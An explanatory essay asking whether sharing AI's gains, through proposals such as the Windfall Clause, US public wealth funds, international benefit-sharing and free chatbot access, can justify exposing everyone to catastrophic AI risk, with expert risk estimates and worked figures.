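# Can sharing the benefits of AI justify exposing everyone to its risks?

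## What does it mean to make benefit-sharing a condition for imposing AI risk?

Benefit-sharing is the practice of giving people a share of the gains from an activity because they bear its risks or contributed to it. The idea predates artificial intelligence (AI) and appears in medical research, treaties on genetic resources and agreements with towns that host waste sites. A few companies are developing the most capable AI systems, and many researchers think this technology could kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity. The people who bear that risk include billions who will never own a share in those companies and may never use their products, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it. A common reply to this concern is that the risk becomes acceptable if they all share in what AI produces.

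One argument close to that reply comes from Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They ask what good policy would look like if superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human abilities, were to arrive this century. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She carries her share of the risk anyway. Fairness therefore requires, they argue, that she also get a commensurate portion of the benefits if things turn out well. In steps:

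1. Creating superintelligent AI carries some risk of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.
2. That risk falls on every living person, including those who take no part in the project and never agreed to it.
3. When one party's project puts other people at risk, fairness requires that those people get a commensurate share of the benefits if the project goes well.
4. So fairness requires that everyone alive during the dangerous transition get such a share.
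5. So anyone who gives weight to fairness should want AI development to provide "a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing" to everybody it puts at risk.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Bostrom and colleagues do not defend. They go directly from the claim that everyone bears the risk to the claim that fairness requires sharing the benefits. This is partly because of their method, which they call a vector field approach. They try to stay neutral between ethical theories and ask only which way the unusual circumstances of superintelligence should push a person's existing views. They argue that however much weight you put on sharing today, you should put more on it when a project endangers everyone. That is why step 5 is addressed only to people who already care about fairness. But someone can care a great deal about fairness and still reject step 3, because they think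 fairness requires asking the girl's village first, or leaving it alone.

The paper then extends the point beyond AI. Economists call a risk imposed on outsiders an externality, and the paper argues that policymakers often overlook such risks. Under its Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers should consider arranging payment for people put at risk by someone else's activity. The payment covers the "probabilistic harm", so people are paid for bearing the risk of injury, even if no injury occurs. The principle matters most where nobody could pay full damages afterwards, because the victim is dead or the person responsible lacks money and insurance, and human extinction is an especially clear case.

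A footnote adds that policymakers should not apply the principle in a way that deters socially desirable risk-taking, such as experiment and innovation. Suppose a vaccine laboratory must pay its neighbours for the risk of a leak but collects nothing from the strangers its vaccine protects. It bears the full cost of its work but gets only part of the benefit, so it will do too little. It might make better choices if it did not have to pay for the risk either. AI developers could make the same argument, but it only works if building superintelligence is socially desirable, which is the point in dispute.

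### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

"The risk is acceptable if the gains are shared" can mean at least three things. Suppose a baker wants to put a wood-fired oven on the ground floor of a block of flats. The oven would increase the risk of fire for everyone upstairs, and she offers the residents a share of her profits.

If paying the residents a cut is a *necessary* condition, she wrongs them by lighting the oven without paying. She may still wrong them after paying if the flue is cracked and she never had it inspected. If the cut is a *sufficient* condition, she may light the oven once she has paid, even with a cracked flue. If it is a *contributing* condition, the cut strengthens a justification that also rests on other things, such as the inspection, a sprinkler system and a vote of the residents. It might decide a close case, but she might not need it if the flue is very good.

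Sharing the benefits is a necessary condition if lighting the oven would be wrong without it, even with every other safeguard in place. It is a sufficient condition if lighting the oven would be fine with no other safeguard. A contributing condition can be neither necessary nor sufficient and still help justify the risk.

The claim that sharing the benefits is enough to justify imposing a risk seems implausible for a bakery. But a person needs something close to that claim if universal prosperity is their whole answer to the charge of gambling with other people's lives.

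Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness requires giving the girl a share of the benefits, but they do not claim that giving her one makes the risk permissible. The structure of their paper suggests otherwise. They list AI safety as a separate item, under efficiency, and call for working control techniques and a cautious approach. They want a strong proposal to satisfy every item on their list to a high degree, so a developer who shared the benefits generously but neglected safety would not meet their standard.

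Calling benefit-sharing "necessary" slightly overstates their view. They call it a desideratum, a quality that makes a policy better. By their fairness norms, AI development without sharing is unfair, but they do not call it forbidden. The safest statement of their view is that whoever imposes this risk owes a share of the benefits to the people who bear it. It takes a further premise to conclude that anyone who provides that share may impose the risk. For example, a baker can owe her neighbours compensation for smoke damage without having the right to keep filling their homes with smoke.

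### Sharing a gain and paying for a risk

The choice between compensation and benefit-sharing makes a large difference, because the amount people receive depends on different things in each case. Bostrom and colleagues write "compensation or benefit-sharing" as if the choice mattered little.

Suppose the oven has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying a flat worth €200,000, so the flat's owner has an expected loss of €200 a year. Compensation is sized to that loss or risk, so the baker owes €200 even in a year when the bakery loses money. A 2% share of profits, by contrast, would pay the owner nothing that year and €1,000 in a year when profits reach €50,000. Either scheme could pay the owner far more than the other, depending on the bakery's profits.

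The Azerbaijani girl's portion is a share of this kind, since it arrives only if things turn out well. So is the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI firms to give away part of any extremely large profits. The Risk Compensation Principle instead concerns compensation. Its strongest rationale is that dead people cannot collect damages, which favours paying people while they are alive and the outcome is still open. The paper's list of goals for good policy combines the two ideas: everybody should get some share of the benefit *in compensation for* the risk. But a share of future profits may be worth much more or much less than the risk, and requiring the two to be "commensurate" does not provide a way to measure whether they match.

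Compensating people for AI risk is harder to calculate than sharing the benefits with them. Compensation requires a probability for the catastrophe and a value for each person's life, which is what they stand to lose. Sharing requires only accounts of the benefits and a rule for dividing them.

### Exposure, contribution and beneficence

Many people want the gains from AI spread widely for reasons unrelated to its dangers. The Asilomar principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI, include one that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected reasons for this principle. The psychologist Joshua Greene said that such power should not belong to whoever gets it first. Even the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is among the most pessimistic people in the field about extinction,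 argued from inequality, worrying that early access would turn the rich into the super-rich and help dictators hold on to power.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a much longer case in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, published in July 2026. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies that are both transformative and highly beneficial. Both work at Google DeepMind, though they write for themselves. Two of their five arguments matter most here because they offer clear alternatives to exposure to risk as a reason for sharing benefits.

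One possible basis for sharing AI's benefits is beneficence, the general duty to do good. Its demanding form comes from act consequentialism, the theory that each of us must always bring about the best overall result, which many philosophers reject as asking too much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a milder principle, that you ought to achieve something extraordinarily good if you can do so with little sacrifice. An obvious objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. They answer that the cost should be weighed against the size of the gain, but concede that on some moral views, the absolute cost matters instead.

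Bostrom and colleagues make a related argument, separate from the one about the girl. If world output grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would give every person $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, sharing even a small fraction would help people a great deal, and the most important thing is to make sure the share does not fall to zero.

The other ground is contribution. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a "global tree of knowledge" in which AI grew out of centuries of accumulated science and still draws on schools, public laboratories, online data, power grids and the labour of miners. On this view, people who contributed, even indirectly, should get something back. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the objection that a fisherman on a remote island or a small child may have contributed nothing. They reply that nobody can untangle who contributed what, so it is more practical to share with everyone,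 and that for children the case may have to rest on keeping the whole system of knowledge healthy. This is a sensible reason for a broad policy, but it is a weak basis for a particular child's claim, since it includes her mainly because leaving her out would be difficult.

A claim based on exposure avoids that problem, because a person only has to be alive and subject to the risk. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention the imposition of risk only in a list of further arguments they do not develop, saying that developers may owe compensation or payment to the people affected. They also separate the claim to benefit from any claim to have a say in how the technology is governed or to see its risks controlled.

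If an AI system were perfectly safe, people would still have claims to its benefits from contribution and beneficence, but none from exposure. So a developer who pays only what it owes on the first two grounds has offered nothing for the risk. Similarly, if the residents had lent the baker money for her oven, repaying the loan would not settle the question of the fire hazard. A single payment could satisfy all three claims on the developer, but only if it were large enough to cover everything owed.

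### How likely is the catastrophe?

The argument from exposure requires only that AI pose some risk. But basing the size of a payment on that risk requires a numerical estimate of it, and expert estimates differ greatly.

Estimates of AI risk also cover different events. Extinction means that AI kills everyone. Catastrophe more broadly includes the death of a large part of humanity, or its permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey, conducted in October 2023, included a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and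 After a Public Event* (2026), and individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The next round, sent out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. About one in ten of the people invited replied, and the researchers who ran the survey suspect that it under-represents researchers at the leading developers.

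Some of those insiders have since given higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50%, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At the extremes, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

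These figures are judgements about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a track record. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while saying that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The answers also depend on who is asked. The self-selected audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most and concluded that existential risk was not what concerned them, according to Responsible AI UK's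 *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. That result is limited evidence about probability, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something nearer.

The most useful figures for sizing the girl's claim come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, because its forecasters answered a precise question. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. In May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. If deaths were random and the girl lived through the whole period, her own chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least 1 in 500 on the slow path and at least 1 in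 100 on the fast one. Compensation proportional to that risk would therefore be about five times larger on the fast path, which is the one developers are trying to bring about.

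## What have AI developers and governments offered to share?

The offers that developers and governments have made so far do not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Most would give people a share of AI companies' profits or stock, and their proponents usually talk about lost jobs and concentrated wealth. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the most detailed terms.

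### How the Windfall Clause would work

A company that signs the clause commits itself perhaps decades before it owes anything. The clause measures profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues set a rough threshold for a windfall at annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product. They prefer a percentage to a dollar amount because a profit that looks extraordinary today might look modest in a much larger economy.

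The amount owed is calculated in brackets, like income tax, so each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues apply an illustrative set of brackets to a firm whose profits equal 2% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, which is close to today's level, that firm earns $2.4 trillion before tax.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Firm's profit in this bracket | Payment |
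|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The firm owes $250.8 billion, which is about 10% of its profits and 0.209% of world output. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that comes to about $31 each for the year.

Nearly all of this money comes from the third bracket. A firm with profits equal to 1% of world output would owe $10.8 billion, or $1.35 per person. Above that level it keeps at least half of every extra dollar, so it never gains by holding its profits down. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm profitable enough to reach even the second bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

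These sums are far below the $40,000 a year that Bostrom and colleagues imagined for every person in a world economy at least 50 times larger. In such an economy, with the same population, the firm in the example would pay about $1,570 per person. The gap remains mostly because they imagined sharing 5% of world output, about 24 times the share this firm would give.

The clause could also pay out without giving each person any money at all. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients:

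- A *Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund* would have experts in fields such as public health and economics make grants to the most cost-effective projects for improving people's lives.
- A *Windfall Trust* would hold the money for every living person, or perhaps every adult, in equal shares.
- An *AI for Good Fund* would pay teams to apply AI to problems such as disease and poverty, guided by the United Nations' development goals.

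Only the trust would give the girl in Azerbaijan a claim of her own. The wellbeing fund might do more good per dollar, because it could send the money to the poorest places, but it might also spend nothing in her village. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the fund could reserve a set amount for projects in every country. Oddly, the trust could use its money to buy the firm or some of its assets, which would return part of the pledged money to the firm's investors.

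The reasons they give for the clause would apply even if AI were perfectly safe. They want to help people who lose their jobs to automation, limit extreme inequality, keep society stable during a fast transition and strengthen the norm that AI should serve the common good. They describe the payments to displaced workers as a sort of "unemployability insurance". These reasons give no special claim to someone who keeps their job but faces a risk of extinction.

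#### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain customers' goodwill and recruit more easily. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A government may also hesitate to nationalise or heavily tax a company that has promised the country's citizens a share of its profits.

Signing is also cheap as long as enormous profits are unlikely. If a company sees a 1% chance of earning 2% of world output in some future year, its expected payment for that year is about $2.5 billion, or 1% of what it would owe if it earned that much.

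This helps with a legal problem. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest and charitable gifts must be reasonable. Courts there have used the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide, and the payment in the example slightly exceeds it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the commitment by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would with stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for a company valued at about $100 million earlier that year, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth.

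The low probability also makes the promise worth less to the people it is supposed to help. A 1% chance of receiving $31 is worth 31 cents. If enormous profits become more likely, the promise becomes more valuable to them but also more expensive for the company, which then has less reason to sign unless the political benefits grow too.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause acts too late. By the time it pays out, a firm with perhaps tens of thousands of employees would control an unprecedented share of the world's output and be dividing less than 2% of its profits among billions of people. That percentage fits the illustrative brackets only if the firm's profits are barely above 1% of world output. If they reached 2% of world output, the firm would give away about a tenth of them. But the objection about timing doesn't depend on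 the percentage, because even a generous payment would leave the firm with most of its wealth and power. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause is far from enough to deal with extreme inequality.

No leading AI developer has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had a related arrangement that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

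### What the developers have promised

The leading developers have all promised, in general terms, to benefit everyone. OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind's mission is to "ensure AI benefits everyone", according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal documents. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. All three statements cover the girl in Azerbaijan, but none includes an amount or a date, so she could not use them to work out what anyone owes her.

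In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) listed "universal prosperity" among its principles and described it as a future where everyone can have an excellent life. The agenda covers new risks from AI under a separate principle, resilience. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, which reached people unevenly at first but changed ordinary life as access spread (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work humans can, to empower billions of people instead of a handful of companies or governments, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone*. On this view, people would benefit largely by using the technology, including free versions,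 and would not need to receive any money.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, holds the largest sum that a developer has actually set aside. According to Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, the Foundation held shares worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025 and would receive more if the business reached a valuation milestone (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). The stake may be worth considerably more now because the company's valuation has risen.

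The Foundation's first commitment was $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", which means protecting society from the dangers of AI. If the resilience work succeeds, it will make people exposed to those dangers safer, whether or not they ever receive a payment. It is therefore closer to a safety measure than to a share of the gains, and much of its benefit would come before anyone knew how AI had turned out. The health research could benefit people almost anywhere, but only as treatments reach them. The Foundation's wealth consists of OpenAI stock, so its ability to fund either depends on the company's success.

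Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He presented the pledge as part of an answer to the extreme concentration of wealth that AI might cause. The sum could be very large, but people exposed to AI's risks would benefit only if the founders gave to causes that help them.

### Proposals to give Americans a stake

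In 2026 the discussion in the United States turned to proposals to put shares in AI companies into a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public purposes. Alaska has run a similar fund with its oil money since the 1970s and pays its residents a yearly dividend.

OpenAI proposed a national fund on April 6, 2026, among other policy ideas reported that day in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would buy long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. Every citizen would receive returns directly, including people with no money in the stock market, as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* notes. OpenAI said the gains might otherwise concentrate in a few firms like itself. The same document warned that people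 could lose control of AI, but it proposed the fund as a remedy for concentrated wealth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so the fund was a suggestion for governments to consider and did not commit OpenAI to pay anything.

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more demanding version. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares collected into a new national fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends and finance housing and other public needs. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) links to a Sanders press release that values the fund at $7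 trillion.

Sanders argued that the public should "reclaim what was stolen from us" (quoted in Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). This is closest to the argument from contribution, but unlike Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's version, it claims that the companies took something that was not theirs. If so, handing over half their stock is restitution, and it would not compensate the public for any danger the companies go on to create.

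President Trump also liked the idea of a public stake, though he gave a different reason. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said of the American public on June 5 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Officials had begun to explore buying shares in AI companies and passing the proceeds on to households (Chen, 2026, *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*). No legal mechanism for this existed, although the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Later that month Trump said that Americans would like AI better if they could benefit from its success (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Making AI more popular would be just as good a reason to share if the public were wrong about the risks.

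Altman followed with his own plan in July. Each leading American developer would give 5% of its stock to a government-backed fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes giving Trump administration 5% equity stake* reports that he believed this was the best way to let the public share in the AI boom, but that it was unclear whether the other companies would agree. Anthropic was instead exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans out of taxes on the AI sector. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted better relations with the Trump administration, and that the plan would probably need Congress's approval.

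Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5% of six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would be worth about $800 billion. They support a fund but think Altman's would run out. If the government sold a tenth of its original shares each year while the price rose by 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have nothing left. That averages roughly $410 a year for each of about 340 million Americans. They would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which keeps its investments and contributes more to the national budget than oil does.

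Dividing each pool equally gives a rough sense of scale, although only some of these plans would pay people directly.

| Offer | Size | Equal share | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, one firm at 2% of world output | $251 billion a year | $31 a year for each person alive | A firm signs and then earns windfall profits |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake, October 2025 | $130 billion | $16, once, for each person alive | The Foundation sells shares or collects dividends |
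| Altman's 5% stakes | $800 billion | $2,350, once, for each American | Congress and the companies agree |
| Sanders's 50% stock tax | $7 trillion | $20,600, once, for each American | Congress passes the bill |

The American plans look generous mainly because they cover so few people. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and the girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing from any of these funds. If the Sanders fund belonged to everyone alive, each person's share would be $875. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in its April paper that the solutions "must ultimately be global", but a fund for one country's citizens cannot compensate the other 96% of the world for a risk they also bear.

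None of these plans had become law by the end of 2026, and the later proposals moved away from a universal payment. In November, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published an essay modelled on Roosevelt's New Deal (summarised in Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*). He proposed tax incentives for people who learn to use AI, easier access to capital for entrepreneurs, and new ways for employees to own part of their companies and share in the profits. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that nothing in the plan obliges companies to share the wealth that automation creates. Employee ownership would also leave out anyone who doesn't work for such a company, including most of the people exposed to AI's risks.

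Around the start of December, the White House was discussing a government stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Capitalist's *Analyst*. The White House had announced no terms and made no formal approach. The analyst quoted in favour of the stake cited Nvidia's strategic importance, which is a reason for the government to own shares but not obviously a reason to pay anyone a dividend.

Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI companies, but he does not treat that ownership as permission for the companies to take catastrophic risks. In December he called AI a national emergency and promoted a bill that would make companies suspend advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports.

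### Sharing between countries

A fund for Americans doesn't help people elsewhere, so researchers have also studied how countries with advanced AI could share its benefits with countries that lack it. A report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, by Dennis and colleagues, describes three options.

The first option is to share the *resources* for building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. This would help a country develop its own systems instead of depending on foreign ones. But it is the riskiest option, because the same resources could help someone build a dangerous system. It might also slow the leading countries, which would delay benefits for everyone else.

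The second option is *access* to finished systems, through apps, paid connections that let other software use a model, or models that anyone can download. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* rates this as relatively practical but warns that it needs careful controls against misuse. It could also be redundant, since companies already sell or give away their products in most countries. People without computers or reliable internet would gain little from access to even the best model.

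The third is *money*, from company profits or taxes. It could come as cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund. Money is the most flexible option for the people who receive it, but it gives them no say in how the technology develops, and somebody has to persuade a government or company to pay.

Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk measures such as basic digital infrastructure and AI tools for health, education and other development goals. These could begin now, before any windfall exists. They would mostly help people in low- and middle-income countries. Because the reason for helping is poverty, someone in Norway who is equally exposed to AI's risks would have no claim.

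In December 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a related proposal, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which combines the redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety", so a scheme that spread the benefits by spreading dangerous systems would not qualify. The main concern is that billions of people, especially in poorer countries, may otherwise miss out on AI's benefits. This concern about exclusion would still apply if AI posed no catastrophic risk, although the safety conditions would then matter much less.

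The United States or China might offer other countries access to AI to gain allies, open markets for its own companies or limit a rival's influence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could then threaten to withdraw the benefits to make a weaker one comply. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* predicts that sharing, on its current course, will reinforce the concentration of power in the United States and China.

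One of these strategic reasons does involve catastrophic risk. A state with advanced AI could offer benefits to other countries if they follow safety rules, such as agreeing not to develop dangerous systems. If the rules worked, everyone would be safer, including people who received nothing. But such a deal rewards governments for helping to reduce the risk, and the size of the reward depends on how much their cooperation is worth. A country that could build a dangerous system, or that controls something developers need, can ask for a lot. The girl's village can do neither, so it has nothing to bargain with, even though its people could die in the same catastrophe.

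## Does free or cheap access to AI products count as sharing the benefits?

Most plans for sharing money from AI depend on a future windfall or a new law, but free chatbots already exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million paying subscribers, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Roughly eleven in twelve users therefore pay nothing. Developers can argue that they are already sharing the benefits of AI, on a scale no fund has approached.

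Altman and Pachocki want to go further and "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" to use however they choose. The best argument for this is that a capable tool may be worth more than a cheque, because it can help someone understand a medical bill, learn a skill or start a business. Foreigners can use it as easily as Americans, and Congress doesn't have to pass a law first. On this view, the girl in Azerbaijan needs only a phone and an internet connection to get her share.

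### How much the tools are worth to their users

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. A free product can produce a lot of it while adding almost nothing to measured economic output. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated that Americans gained $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

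In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access, which came to $124.50. Multiplying that by 12 months and about 115 million users gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the July 2026 total at $183 billion.

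The typical user gets much less than the average. Half of the users in March would have given up AI for a month for $11.40, while 12% refused even $500. If each of those who refused is counted at $500, the most the method allows, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. Their true figure may be higher, or it may be lower, because the offers were hypothetical and it is easy to turn down money that isn't real.

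The total also depends on how many people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on a survey in which 56% of American adults said they did. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of working-age Americans at 31.3%, based on data from Microsoft's products adjusted for market share. That figure lowers the surplus to about $96 billion. This is still several times the $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide were expected to spend on these tools in 2025, so the finding that users get most of the value probably holds.

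However, the estimate leaves out harm to third parties, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, and a risk of catastrophe is such a harm. The $172 billion figure shows that Americans value chatbots, but they could value them just as much if the companies building them were taking terrible risks.

### People who bear the risk but don't use AI

The figures on use around the world come from Microsoft, which measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during each period. *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) gives the 2025 figures. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* gives those for early 2026, except the global figure, which comes from IT-Online.

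| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, in percentage points | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 17.8% |

AI use is growing in both richer and poorer countries, but the gap between them is widening in percentage points. In early 2026, people in richer countries were about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in poorer ones, a ratio that has barely changed since the first half of 2025. More than four in five working-age people worldwide did not use it. ChatGPT has grown quickly since then, so the share of people using AI is probably higher now, but billions still get no direct benefit.

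Many of the people exposed to AI's risks could not use a free chatbot. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* lists what a person needs first, including electricity, an internet connection, digital skills and a language the models handle well. People who lack these could still die in a catastrophe caused by AI.

A developer could reply that people benefit indirectly. The girl's doctor might use AI to reach a better diagnosis, or her parents might pay less for goods that a company designed with AI. These gains are real where they occur, and the surplus estimates miss them. But they depend on what the doctor and the company do with the technology, so they are a weak basis for telling the girl that she has received her share. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper addressed to G20 ministers, concedes that wide use is not enough to spread the economic gains: "Access alone will not deliver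 that result." It warns that large institutions could pull further ahead if they alone can afford the most capable agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

#### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

OpenAI has proposed treating access to AI as a right. Lehane (2025), in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, compares AI to electricity and clean water and argues that nobody should be "locked out of modern life" because they can't afford it. The right would include free and useful tools, education in how to use them, and the freedom to switch providers and take your data with you. In April 2026 OpenAI listed this right alongside a public wealth fund in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*.

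If every country adopted such a right and made it work, that would answer much of the objection about people who don't use AI. The girl would have a claim to access because she is a person, whether or not she was a profitable customer. She could still choose not to use AI, but her village's lack of a connection would no longer prevent her from using it.

A right also requires somebody to have a duty, and Lehane gives most of the duties to governments. They would teach AI in schools, adopt it in public agencies and speed up planning for power plants and data centres. He notes that most users of OpenAI's products pay nothing, but he doesn't specify how much free service a developer would owe anyone. If a government pays a developer to serve people who cannot afford AI, those people benefit, but taxpayers do the sharing and the developer gains a customer.

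OpenAI's record on public provision is mixed. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* points out that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that included a public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. The article acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected more to a single state making the rules, or to the bill's details, than to its general goals.

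### What users give in return

Suppose the baker with the wood-fired oven charges the residents upstairs €2 for a loaf they would have paid €3 for. They gain €1 of consumer surplus on each loaf, but she can't reasonably count that as payment for the fire risk, because a customer across town who faces no risk gains the same amount. Almost every business that sells something people want creates consumer surplus, so if that were enough to compensate the neighbours, hardly any popular business would owe them anything.

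ChatGPT's free plan is not quite free, because its users see advertisements in exchange for access. OpenAI also shows ads on Go, which launched in the United States at $8 a month, but not on its more expensive plans. By October 2026 the ads had reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. When the company began testing ads, it made the trade explicit by letting free users turn them off if they accepted fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

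OpenAI presents the ads as a way to fund broader access. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* also describes them as a way to increase revenue before a possible stock market listing, and the ads could serve both purposes.

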